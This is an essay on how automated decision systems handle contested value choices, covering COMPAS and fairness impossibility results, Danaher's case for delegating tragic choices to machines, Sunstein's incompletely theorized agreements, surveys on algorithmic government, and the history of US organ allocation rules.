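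The conflict extends beyond COMPAS. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered scores that estimate a probability instead of sorting people into two categories. They set three conditions. First, scores should match actual reoffending rates within each group, so that among people with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent of each group reoffend. Second, reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups. Third, non-reoffenders should also have the same average score in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. Even meeting all three approximately requires one of those exceptions to hold approximately.

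Their theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so defenders of formal systems can use it. Broward's judges faced the same conflict before they had software, but there was no table of their results for people to argue over. Nobody could have calculated a judge's false positive rate directly, because people in jail have little chance to show that they would have stayed out of trouble.

Researchers have since made the trade-off more precise. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures how far a score departs from each kind of fairness, so officials can compare degrees of unfairness instead of only checking whether each criterion is met. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite list of them. The older proofs treat behaviour as fixed, but *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026)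 shows that if people respond to the rule applied to them, some rules can in theory equalise both the error rates and the PPV. A court that wanted to rely on this would need to know how defendants respond to its rule.

The base rates may be unreliable because COMPAS data record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police clear 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every rate in the table could be misleading.

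### Visible to whom?

A system's designer can read its objective and threshold, but the public may struggle even to find out that the system exists. LAist reported that California's 2026 inventory of high-risk automated systems listed six, including some that agencies had used for several years. One was COMPAS, which the state's prison department still used. Officials can fix this at little expense by keeping such a list, but someone has to require them to do it.

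Trade secrets are another obstacle. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported that Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions and had shared the basics of its formula, including the use of education and employment, but not the specific calculations. Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* quotes researcher Laurel Eckhouse's 2017 complaint that few makers of such tools had released their data or algorithms.

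Princeton CITP responds that the secrecy is the owner's choice and has nothing to do with computation. An official who gives no reasons is just as opaque. The post proposes partial disclosure, with companies protecting some details and revealing others. The COMPAS case partly supports this, since ProPublica found the disparity from scores and outcomes without seeing the formula. But it also needed Florida's strong open-records laws and reporters with time to match thousands of files. County-wide error rates also don't explain why a particular defendant scored 8.

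Published formulas can also mislead. Another commenter on the Princeton post recalled that his aunt, a biology professor, once gave him her students' marks and asked what weights on tests and homework would produce the grades she had already chosen. Her students could have read the weights and never guessed where they came from. But they could have asked her to justify them, which is harder to do with a grade based on a general impression. To guard against the same problem with a risk score, officials can disclose the alternatives they considered as well as the one they picked.

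Disclosing a trade-off doesn't oblige anyone to listen to objections. John Millington, a reader of the post, wrote that an algorithm is only as accountable to him as the person using it, and that if he has no power over that person, he can do nothing about the decision, however transparent it is. After ProPublica's investigation and the research papers that followed, for example, Broward County officials said they had changed nothing about how they used the scores.

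Elsewhere, public scrutiny has had more effect. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) lists several organisations that responded to complaints of discrimination. Amazon scrapped a CV-screening tool, British police changed a risk tool that flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods, and Facebook altered how it targeted advertisements. He credits outside pressure, including legal action or the threat of it, and thinks such successes are few. These cases suggest that a visible disparity helps mainly people with some leverage, by giving them a better argument.

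The claim that someone must write the value down is weakest for large learned models. The aim of COMPAS can be stated in a sentence, but a language model that screens hardship requests may have learned to predict text and to produce answers that human raters prefer, and neither objective is specifically about hardship. An auditor who tries to infer the model's policy from test cases has to guess which details matter, and can't simply ask the model for its reasons. Narayanan describes producing explanations that are both faithful and understandable as an active research problem.

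An agency can avoid some of this by writing its policy first and using the model only to apply it. Citizens can then argue about the policy, as long as the agency defines the terms it uses.

### What the error rates leave out

Narayanan mainly objects that a score's statistics reveal little about the institution using it. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity, people could still think it unjust to jail someone for a crime he might commit later, and error rates would not settle that question. The same score can also have different effects in different courtrooms. In Kentucky, risk assessment benefited white defendants more than black ones because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did.

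A visible disparity may distract people from a worse fault. Companies that sell automated hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, yet Narayanan knows of no company that has let outsiders test whether its tools predict job performance. One video-interview system, Retorio, gave the same applicant a much higher score after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind her. An audit of error rates can also miss that people have no way to appeal. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021.

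These are good reasons to inspect more than the score, but they don't show that human discretion is easier to inspect. Narayanan raises a harder problem for the defenders. He argues that technical definitions of fairness have themselves become a way to avoid political conflict. Questions about redistribution are bitterly partisan in the United States, and recasting them as statistics makes it look as if experts could settle them. But the experts still have to decide how much disparity is acceptable, which he thinks is a matter for democratic politics. A county that told its engineers to "make the tool fair" would be delegating that decision too, in addition to the value question it was already trying to deal with.

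Narayanan agrees that automation forces somebody to state goals that traditional bureaucracies leave mixed up with their policies, but he doubts that officials know how to state them. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people can't usefully rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and that they discover what they prefer only by choosing between particular policies. When officials can't state an objective, engineers may end up choosing one, though they have no authority to do so and may pick whatever is technically convenient.

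Software can help with Lindblom's problem, though. Trial runs on last year's cases would give a county board concrete results to argue about before it chose a threshold. Narayanan likewise suggests debating values while building and testing the model.

He also describes a way to quantify the values themselves. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. A board that took the survey seriously would have to stop detaining people based on risk scores, or explain publicly why a defendant's freedom should count for less than respondents valued their own.

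## The case for taking some choices out of public dispute

Some scholars think that a society can have good reasons to avoid certain arguments. In 1978 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt published *Tragic Choices*, a study of how societies decide who gets a scarce good, such as kidney dialysis, when people who go without may die. Bobbitt restated its argument in TIME during the Covid-19 pandemic. Every decision about how many dialysis machines to buy puts a price on life, which people like to call priceless. Admitting this would damage a value that societies want to keep, so they tend to disguise these choices.

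Calabresi later made the point with a thought experiment, which Hackney (2014) describes in *Guido Calabresi and American Legal Theory*. An evil deity offers a gift that will make life more enjoyable, and in return will kill 1,000 people a year, at random and horribly. Cars are much the same bargain, which people accept but prefer not to think about in those terms.

Bobbitt separates first-order choices, about how much of a good to provide, from second-order choices, about who receives it. According to a 1978 Kirkus review, *Tragic Choices* considers markets, accountable political bodies, lotteries and custom as ways to make second-order choices, and finds that none is adequate alone. A lottery for ventilators, for instance, ignores what doctors know about each patient's chances. Each method neglects some value until people protest, and the reform that follows neglects another, so societies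 keep changing methods.

Bobbitt reports that during the pandemic a hospital in Paterson, New Jersey, withdrew its rules for prioritising patients when they became public, and that the same thing happened at Elmhurst Hospital in Queens. Without such rules, individual doctors have to decide, and he thinks wealth and race can then affect who gets care. A public outcry over the rules can therefore make the system less fair to patients.

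Yet Bobbitt himself wants explicit rules. He considers honesty as important as efficiency or equality, and associates subterfuge with "less admirable societies". *Tragic Choices* helps explain why a society might hide a choice about who lives, but justifying handing that choice to an AI system requires a further argument.

### What makes a choice tragic

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) offers one argument for taking some choices out of public dispute. Danaher defines a tragic choice as a moral conflict between two or more obligations or values that no decision can reconcile. Whoever decides has to sacrifice one, which leaves a moral "taint" on the decision. His standard example is medical triage, such as deciding who gets a ventilator.

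Some philosophers deny that such choices exist. One argument is that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so a doctor who can save only one of two patients never had a duty to save both. Another is that one duty usually outweighs the other. If the patients are 50 and 80, treating the 50-year-old will probably produce more years of healthy life, so the doctor should save the younger patient with a clear conscience.

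Danaher replies with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man who believes he got married on a Friday, then learns it was a Saturday, drops the first belief. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and at New York University, and chooses Aruba, he may still want New York. Williams thought moral conflicts resemble conflicts of desire. The doctor's obligation to the patient she couldn't save stays with her as regret. Following the philosopher Lisa Tessman, Danaher adds two reasons these conflicts are so common. Values such as freedom and security can't be measured on a single scale, and each person is unique, so helping one doesn't fulfill a duty to another.

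Regret is weak evidence by itself, because people also feel guilty about accidents they could not have prevented. Danaher accepts that his two reasons are controversial, but thinks it may be enough that people find the values impossible to rank or are unsure how to rank them. That saves only part of his argument. Someone unsure still suffers over the decision and would still be relieved to hand it over, but if one option really was better, a person who missed it through carelessness would deserve some blame.

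### Three ways of coping

Danaher thinks that people deal with tragic choices in three ways, each with its own costs:

| | What people do | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusionism | Convince themselves that the choice involves no real loss | Less distress; no paralysis | Rewards ignorance; fails if the conflict keeps coming back |
| Delegation | Give the choice to someone or something else | Moves the burden to a party better able to bear it; can settle disputes between groups | Delegators get out of practice at moral judgement; the burden may crush the few people who take it on |
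| Responsibilisation | Make the choice themselves and accept responsibility for it | Develops moral character; faces the truth | Scapegoating, excessive blame and distress |

Someone who worries about climate change but takes long flights without feeling any conflict is practising illusionism. To show the value of delegation, Danaher imagines two farmers who agree to divide a field fairly but disagree about what is fair. They go to an arbitrator, whose ruling replaces their own judgement. Telling them to "divide it fairly" would not help, since they already agree on that. Danaher takes this account of authority from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that legal institutions exist largely to provide this service.

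Responsibilisation can lead to unfair blame, although it sounds the most admirable of the three. People who dislike the result of a tragic choice often forget that the decision-maker had no good option, and punish her for not sharing their intuitions. They may also blame the wrong person, as in the "moral crumple zones" that Elish described.

### Why a machine might be a cheaper delegate

Delegating a painful choice to another person moves the distress without removing it. *Toughest Triage Allocating Ventilators in a Pandemic* (2020) cites reports of Italian doctors weeping in hospital hallways over their choices, and suggests using a triage committee to shield clinicians from that harm, but the committee's members would then have to live with the decisions. Danaher argues that a machine could make them without anyone suffering in this way. He assumes that present-day machines feel no distress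 about their decisions, and says his argument would not apply to one that did.

The relief comes with a responsibility gap, because people feel it only if they accept that the machine can't be responsible and stop trying to trace responsibility back to a human. Danaher thinks the main benefit comes before the decision, when people no longer regard it as anyone's duty to make the choice and bear its moral burden. In that case, there is no basis for blaming someone afterwards.

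He recommends this only for tragic choices, and only when people are confident that the system is reliable and takes account of the competing values. People also need to keep making enough hard decisions themselves to stay good at making them.

The term "responsibility gap" covers several problems, and Danaher's reasons justify some of these gaps better than others. He cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes between having no one to explain a harm, to blame for it, to pay for it, to prevent it, or to develop the habit of taking responsibility. If every option wrongs somebody, it may well be unfair to blame the person who chose, and Danaher suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm. But his argument gives little reason to excuse anyone from explaining, because an official can describe how a ventilator rule treats age without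 suffering anything like the distress of a doctor at a bedside. His view would be easier to defend if it gave up blame but kept explanation and compensation.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who has argued for closing accountability gaps in cyberoperations and autonomous weapons, reviewed the paper for Jotwell. She discusses its example of content moderators, who check posts for social media companies and often suffer great psychological harm. If software did the job equally well, using it instead would spare them that harm. The paper did not change her position, but she expects her future arguments for closing gaps to be more nuanced.

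The moderators are a less convincing example than they seem, because much of their distress comes from the material they have to look at. A company could spare them that by having software apply rules that its executives wrote and were prepared to defend. The executives would still be responsible for the rules.

### Four objections

One objection is that a lottery would do just as well. If three sailors are on a raft that can carry only two, they can draw lots, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth more. Danaher agrees that lotteries are sometimes best, and notes that computers are good at running large ones. But he thinks other choices need reasons. A health service dividing its money among hospitals has to weigh many considerations that differ in importance, and a lottery would ignore them.

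Critics of lotteries support Danaher on this. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that decision-makers should typically give such resources to the people with the strongest claims. But if some claims are stronger, someone can explain why, so there is less need for a gap in responsibility. If the claims are equal, a lottery is enough. Danaher's case for a machine then applies only to choices where the claims are neither equal nor clearly ranked. People have to supply the weights a machine needs for those choices, whereas a lottery at least makes it obvious that nobody's preferences decided the result.

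The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegating is itself a decision for which people are responsible. If hospital managers let a machine allocate their budget and something goes wrong, he sees no reason why using the machine should relieve them of the responsibility they would have had for allocating it themselves.

Danaher gives three answers. The decision to delegate can be blameless even when making the tragic choice would not have been, just as the farmers can be right to use an arbitrator whatever the ruling. People who understand that a choice is tragic should also be slower to blame those who delegate it. And perhaps nobody should be held responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether a person or a machine makes it.

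The comparison with arbitration holds only in part. Both farmers agreed to use the arbitrator, and neither told her how to rule. Hospital managers choose a system for patients who never agreed to it, and they or their supplier choose its objective. If the last answer is correct, the machine is unnecessary, because the managers could divide the budget themselves and the public should not blame them. Danaher's practical response is that people do blame each other for tragic choices, and machines might be disruptive enough to break the habit. He offers no evidence for this psychological prediction. Di Nucci's argument is stronger on explanation, though Danaher may still be right that the managers deserve less blame.

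Another objection is that the argument excuses agency laundering, the practice of hiding one's responsibility behind a supposedly neutral process. Danaher answers that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, delegating it hides no responsibility that anyone should bear. He concedes that dishonest people could call a choice tragic to escape responsibility. To prevent this, he wants people to ask openly, before they delegate, whether the choice really is tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency.

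His first answer doesn't address the objection from Rubel and colleagues that people could not get the true reasons for a decision, even a correct one. A family whose father was refused a ventilator might accept that nobody was to blame and still want to know whether his age counted against him. The demand for open debate is a much better answer. It would make delegation resemble the case of the democratic chair, but it would also bring back the argument that officials may want to avoid.

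The last objection is that software makes tragic choices harder to ignore, as COMPAS did with the conflict between definitions of fairness. Danaher accepts that some systems have this effect and that it can be a benefit. But he points out that designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without revealing their weights. He thinks this opacity may be an advantage when the choice is tragic.

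This is his least persuasive reply. He wants people to be confident that a system takes the competing values seriously, but it is difficult to be confident about weights that nobody can see. Testing the system on thousands of cases would help, but the results would reveal the trade-off again. A hospital could show the results only to auditors, but a leak could then end the public's illusion, and Danaher himself calls illusionism fragile. Bobbitt likewise doubted that subterfuge could last through the Covid-19 pandemic, because records of who was treated would eventually show what choices people had made.

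Danaher admits that choosing among the three ways of coping is also a tragic choice, which he calls a "meta-tragedy". A society that picks delegation will still feel drawn to take responsibility.

### Who decides that a choice is tragic?

Danaher requires people to establish that a choice is tragic before they delegate it, but he doesn't say who should do this. An official who expects to be blamed has an interest in calling the choice tragic, and Danaher's definition won't restrain her much. He says that public decisions about scarce resources always weigh competing values and affect unique people, which is true even of cutting a library's opening hours. A government could therefore call almost any unpopular cut tragic.

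Scarcity is one thing to check, because it may be avoidable. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces a terrible choice, but the shortage may result from an earlier decision not to buy more. Bobbitt urged the authorities to move patients and equipment between cities, so that hospitals with spare capacity could help those without. If there are unused ventilators 50 miles away, the shortage is an administrative failure, and someone should answer for it.

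It also helps to ask whether each side admits that the other has a genuine claim. Doctors who disagree about which patient to treat usually do. Bail is less clear. Many people accept that both detentions and rearrests do harm and disagree only about how to weigh them, but others think it is always unjust to jail someone for a predicted crime. Calling bail a tragic choice rejects their view. Whether a choice is tragic can therefore itself be a contested value question, and giving that question to a machine would raise the same problem again.

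The body that certifies a choice as tragic should at least not be the one that would be blamed for it. A real advantage of delegation is that a legislature or a panel of citizens could debate a whole class of cases once, sparing doctors and families an argument over each patient. The county that kept its vendor's default threshold did not get this advantage, because it never raised the question.

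### Agreeing on results without agreeing on reasons

A society may be able to avoid a fight over principles without hiding anything. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, observes that people often accept the same result for different reasons. One person wants to protect endangered species for their own sake, another because they keep ecosystems stable, and a third because they may yield new medicines. All three can support the same law. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome and a modest explanation of it but not on the deeper principle.

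His most relevant example is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by what offenders deserved. They also could not base the guidelines on deterrence, because no evidence linked small differences in punishment to differences in crime. So they started from the average sentences judges had imposed in the past and gave specific reasons for any departures.

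The commission did by hand roughly what engineers do when they fit a model to old decisions, and so avoided a dispute that its members could not have resolved. It also ran the same risk, as Sunstein notes, because past practice may reflect ignorance or prejudice. But lawyers could read the guidelines and the reasons for each departure. A model trained on the same criminal sentences might copy past practice more closely and give no reasons.

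Sunstein argues that leaving principles unsettled suits people with little time, lets them show respect for each other's deepest commitments, and allows moral views to change. He adds that it lowers the stakes, because when a court rules against people without rejecting their theory, they "lose a decision, but not the world". For example, a court that detains a defendant under a narrow rule about flight risk has not told him that his freedom matters less than public order.

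But these advantages depend on agreement. If half the county rejects the bail threshold, having software apply it doesn't create agreement. Sunstein also describes legislators who agree on a word such as "reasonable" or "feasible" and leave people outside the deal to decide what it means. An agency that tells a language model to approve "reasonable" hardship requests does the same. Sunstein makes his case mainly for judges, who are unelected, overworked and bound by precedent. He sees no taboo on arguing from first principles in democratic politics, and he says such arguments played a part in the women's movement and the New Deal.

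His account supports delegation best when people with different principles have looked at a system's decisions in sample cases and can all accept them. They would still need short, usable reasons for those decisions, and a way to reopen the agreement if it stopped working.

### Do people want a machine to decide?

Voters who distrust each other's politicians might prefer an arbiter that belongs to no party. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) tested this in *Ad Machina*, a survey experiment that asked about 2,500 people in the United States in summer 2024 whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump, a Republican, first appointed the Fed's chair at the time, Jerome Powell, and Joe Biden, a Democrat, reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell any partisan that a president from either party had appointed him.

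People who learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell supported AI more than those who learned that a president from their own party had. The researchers estimated that, among people whose view of Powell's allegiance changed because of this information, coming to see him as a political opponent raised support for delegating to AI by more than 45 per cent.

This is good evidence that partisanship affects demand for machine arbiters. It is weaker evidence that people want neutrality for its own sake, because the same voters were less interested in a machine when their own side seemed to be in charge. If a government delegated a decision because of such support, the supporters and opponents of delegation could swap places after the next election. Interest rates are also unusually technical, and people who would let AI set them might not let it decide who gets a ventilator.

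Broader surveys find divided opinions. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) analysed survey answers collected in 2019 and 2020 from 16,911 people in Canada and 15 European countries. Respondents were told that an algorithm might replace an official in deciding, for instance, whose taxes to audit or whom a hospital should see first. They were then asked which of eight reasons for using one were acceptable.

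Respondents accepted an average of 4.44 of the eight, and 55.6 per cent accepted at least five. About 19 per cent accepted all eight, and about 19 per cent accepted none. The share accepting a majority ranged from 44.3 per cent in France to 67.2 per cent in Italy. Overall, 64 per cent of respondents accepted reducing fraud against the government, but only 47 per cent accepted making decisions faster. The researchers counted "not sure" as a refusal, so these figures may understate support.

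People can accept a reason for using algorithms and still not want one to judge them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in several European countries that asked people to choose between algorithms and humans. Only 16 per cent preferred algorithms because they were more objective, while 64 per cent felt uneasy about them and preferred humans. In another survey, one in four people in seven European countries said they would let AI make important decisions about running the country. König reports considerable scepticism in some studies and remarkably favourable views in others. All these surveys were carried out before chatbots were widely used, so opinions may have changed since.

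Respondents on the right were more likely to approve of algorithms that made government efficient, while those on the left were more likely to approve of algorithms that made it fair. The two groups could therefore agree to adopt the same system for different reasons, much as Sunstein describes. But someone would still have to choose the system's objective, and a system designed to save money might deny help to people who would receive it under one designed to treat everyone fairly.

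## Settling the values in public first, as in organ allocation

Those who want a society to settle its values first would have a publicly accountable body openly choose the objective before a machine handles any cases. The machine may then make the predictions and do the arithmetic. Of the two invented counties with the same bail threshold, only the one that announced its values before buying the software meets this standard.

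Any answer to a contested value question overrides somebody's values, and officials can't honestly tell the losers that they got the facts wrong. But officials may be able to tell them that they had a hearing, that the people who decided had the authority to do so, that the reasons are on record, and that they can try to change the rule next year. People who lose elections accept the result on much the same grounds. If a vendor's default setting decides the question, the losers have no such grounds for accepting it, even if a vote would have produced the same answer.

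David Robinson, who studies how public bodies govern software, makes the ordinary democratic argument for this approach. In a Russell Sage Foundation interview, *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, he said that people who have to live under a rule should have a voice in setting it. Settling the values in public goes further than the open debate Danaher wanted on whether a choice is tragic, because the public debate also determines the weights.

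People also disagree about what makes a procedure fair, so the argument may just replace one dispute with another. But they tend to agree that some procedures are unfair, such as a transplant committee that never hears from patients. A harder problem is that a fair vote can still wrong a minority, so defenders of the view usually want legal limits on what the vote can decide.

### Decisions to keep away from prediction

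Some critics don't think public approval of an objective is enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They use four ways of running college admissions to show what the class includes. Only one belongs to it, which is predicting each applicant's first-year grades and admitting those with the highest predictions. The other three are admitting everyone with a high enough test score and one extracurricular activity, training a model on the college's admissions officers' past decisions, and having a model rank high schools and admitting pupils from the best ones.

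Wang and colleagues think politics remains in such a system, even though it "seems to remove politics from policymaking" because whatever predicts best becomes the policy. They list seven recurring faults. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they predict something else. The training data may come from a different population. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any method, and accuracy differs between groups. A proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. People also change their behaviour to suit the score. The paper examines eight prominent systems, including COMPAS, and finds full or partial evidence of all seven faults in each.

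Public debate about values would not fix most of these problems. Designers built one American bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment, on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in the original cases, and courts there detain too many people as a result. A county board could hold careful hearings, vote to detain anyone with a 30 per cent risk, and still jail people whose real risk was nearer 3 per cent.

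To show how odd the practice would look in an unfamiliar setting, Wang and colleagues invent a state, West Dakota, that abolishes its minimum driving age and licenses anyone whose predicted accident risk is low. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores. Parents can't plan for a second car because nobody knows when a child will qualify, and teenagers who fail can't find out why. Wang and colleagues think bail and hiring scores seem more acceptable only because people have got used to them.

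They call these systems "presumptively illegitimate", which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use one. The presumption is stronger when a government decides, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes a burden, as bail does, rather than offering an opportunity. They object little to a travel agency predicting who is about to book a holiday. The abstract of the version published in 2024 makes the milder claim that such systems "fail on [their] own terms".

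Their argument is mostly about performance, so it would weaken if the predictions improved. People who think it is always wrong to jail someone for a crime he has not committed would object no matter how accurate the predictions were. Wang and colleagues also say that prediction leaves little room for weighing values against each other, and that agencies often don't notice they are handing policy to a vendor when they buy a tool.

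Wang and colleagues suggest two replacements that people can understand and argue about. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt that it would suit bail. The other is a list of categories, which American officials used when Covid-19 vaccines were scarce. The officials put health workers near the front, partly because those workers had earned it, and took older people in descending order of age, rather than ranking everybody by predicted risk of death. People could remember the list, dispute it and work out roughly when their turn would come. But categories are crude, and Wang and colleagues concede that well-organised groups can lobby their way onto such a list.

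### Rewriting the American kidney rules

Americans have argued about who should get kidney treatment since 1960, when Belding Scribner, a doctor in Seattle, made a Teflon tube that allowed a patient to have dialysis indefinitely. He had four machines and far more patients than they could treat. Scribner thought doctors were experts on medicine but not on ethics, so he had them decide who was medically eligible and left the final choice to a committee of local people that included a minister, a housewife and a banker. When the public learned about the committee, many people were appalled, and two critics wrote that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". The committee had no clear rules and seemed to favour men with families to support.

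Congress ended that dispute in the early 1970s by paying for everyone's dialysis. Rationing returned in the 1980s, when a new drug made transplants between strangers practical but there were never enough kidneys. A 1984 law required a national computer system for matching organs with patients according to "medical criteria". Those criteria can't determine who should get a kidney, however, because many patients would benefit from the same one. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes the rules, reserves at least a quarter of the seats on its board for patients, donors and their families.

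By 2003 the rules depended mainly on how long a patient had waited. Old patients sometimes received young kidneys that would outlast them, while young patients received old kidneys that soon failed. The network began a review that lasted until December 2014. Robinson tells the history of the review in *Voices in the Code* (Russell Sage Foundation, 2022).

The first serious proposal was to give each kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life from it. At a public meeting in Dallas in February 2007, a 54-year-old traffic engineer named Clive Grawe objected. He had an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys, and he had delayed their failure by looking after himself. Under the proposal, he would go to the back of the queue because the delay meant he was older when he needed a transplant. In simulations of the proposal, the share of transplants going to people in their twenties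 tripled, while the share going to people over 50 fell by about half.

In a talk at Data & Society, a research institute, Robinson said the network gave up the pure version of this plan after Grawe's appeal, but official documents complicate this account. The network was still asking for comments on the idea in September 2008 (OPTN 2008). In OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012), the committee later explained that the method was too complicated and that a patient's priority could change sharply from one offer to the next. Grawe's appeal and these problems may both have mattered, but the appeal probably had less influence than the simulations, which showed everyone at the meetings who would lose.

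The second proposal reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients likely to live longest and gave patients within 15 years of the donor's age priority for the rest. Federal officials warned that this might break the Age Discrimination Act, and the committee dropped it.

The compromise kept only the first half. Adults in the top fifth for expected survival get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, after children, past living donors and patients who are especially hard to match. Waiting time mainly determines who gets the other kidneys. The committee predicts survival with a regression on age, years on dialysis, any earlier transplant, and diabetes. Under the published formula, a 30-year-old with diabetes gets about the same score as a 48-year-old without it if neither has started dialysis.

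Using many more facts would have improved the committee's formula only slightly. Given two random recipients, the formula correctly identifies the one who will live longer about 69 per cent of the time. A model with every available factor would be right about 71 per cent of the time. The committee gave up those two percentage points for a rule that a patient can work out on paper. It also used the prediction only to sort people into two groups, and ranked people within each group by points that it had chosen openly.

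The formula still includes age, which the law allowed even though it did not allow the age-matching plan. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, explains that a federally funded programme may use age as a stand-in for something it needs to know but can't practically measure. A government representative thought age was a suitable stand-in for conditions such as heart disease. Eidelson thought the new plan was plausibly legal, but he was not certain. He was more troubled that the legal test depends only on whether age is a good enough proxy. Older patients might object that the rule treats their lives as worth less, and he feared that the test would end discussion of that objection too early. The law limited what the procedure could decide, as defenders of fair procedure want, but it also narrowed what people argued about.

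### What the reform achieved and what it cost

Based on a simulation, the committee projected that its plan would add 8,380 years of life annually. The clearest results measured later concern race. The old rules had counted waiting time from when a patient joined the list, which gave an advantage to those with good access to doctors. The new rules also counted earlier time on dialysis, and the racial gap in the chance of a transplant narrowed sharply. After two years, a former chair of the kidney committee told UNOS, the non-profit that ran the network, that the under-representation of Black and Hispanic patients among recipients had "now disappeared".

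The new rules' effect on survival is harder to judge. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* raised the possibility that middle-aged recipients had accounted for most of an increase in deaths. But Lindblad, Wilk and Stewart (2019), in *Exploring the Drivers of the Early Decline in One-Year Patient Survival*, found that one-year survival soon returned to its earlier level. They attributed most of the dip to a backlog of patients who had spent many years on dialysis and received kidneys as soon as the rules changed.

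The reform was very slow. Public comment on the final plan closed in December 2012, and the new rules took effect two years later. If the committee's projection was right, patients lost nearly 17,000 years of life to that two-year delay alone. Some of that time went into building the system, but the ten years of argument before it also did harm, because the old rules stayed in force throughout.

Robinson describes an "earned, mutual acquiescence" among participants whom the process had partly worn down, and doesn't claim that they reached a consensus. That is less than a fair procedure is supposed to produce. Thinking they had a fair hearing gives people a reason to accept the rule, but being too exhausted to keep objecting may not. Still, Robinson thinks many participants did come to regard the process as legitimate, and that their opinions changed as they listened to one another.

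Robinson also points out that organ allocation has advantages other fields lack. Patients on dialysis spend about 12 hours a week in clinics, where they meet the doctors who write policy. The transplant community is small, and it depends on public confidence because organs are donated. Defendants awaiting trial have none of these advantages. Even among kidney patients, he suspects that those who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening are mostly people who already have good care. Companies that consult the public about how a chatbot should behave also have to decide whom to ask.

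### What ten years of meetings missed

In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the network's map, which divided the country into zones. A lung from a donor in nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient farther away because that patient lived in the donor's zone. Within a week, under pressure from the courts, the network replaced the lung zones with circles around donor hospitals.

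Kidney allocation used the same zones. Robinson read thousands of pages from the kidney debate and found hardly any discussion of the zones. Yet an official analysis showed that a patient's zone affected their chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that was not supposed to matter. After the network removed the zones from the kidney rules, transplant rates rose by 29 per cent overall and 38 per cent for Black candidates, according to OPTN monitoring after two years. Other things changed in that period, so removing the zones may not account for the whole rise.

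Holman's case shows a limit to what a fair procedure can justify. Patients who lost the argument over age had at least taken part in it. Nobody had asked people in her position about the boundaries, so the long deliberation gave them no reason to accept the result.

Some value choices were hidden in technical details. A patient not yet on dialysis could start collecting waiting time once a standard measure of kidney function fell to 20. The committee spent years considering when waiting time should begin, and its 2012 plan kept that threshold. But laboratories estimated kidney function with formulas that included race and gave Black patients a higher figure than other patients with the same blood test result. Black patients therefore reached the threshold later and had less waiting time. The network began restoring the lost time in January 2023, and OPTN/SRTR reported that Black patients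 had the largest gains in transplant rates from deceased donors in 2024.

The score that rated donated kidneys also included race. For donors between 18 and 50, being African American lowered a kidney's rated quality by as much as being 14 years older. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes research in which the score worked about as well with race removed, or with a genetic test in its place. The committee published every number in the formula, so anyone could have seen the effect of race in 2012. But publication helps only when someone with the time and training examines what was published, which is why Robinson values the separate organisation that analyses and publishes the network's results.

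A kidney formula also can't help anyone who never gets onto the list. Regulators judge hospitals by their patients' survival, so surgeons have a reason to turn away people who might do badly. One surgeon told a meeting that Robinson attended, "I can't afford to be a 95% surgeon in a 97% world." As Eubanks argued about housing in Los Angeles, a careful debate over how to rank people can draw attention away from everything outside the ranking.

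### Choosing weights for lungs

For lungs, the network then asked people directly how much each consideration should count. OPTN (2021) proposed replacing fixed categories with a single composite score for each candidate, and the change took effect on 9 March 2023 (Jiang, Alderete and colleagues, 2026). In a slide presentation from the Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2021), expected survival over one year on the waiting list accounts for 25 per cent of the points, and expected survival over five years after a transplant accounts for another 25 per cent. The rest cover factors such as how hard a patient is to match.

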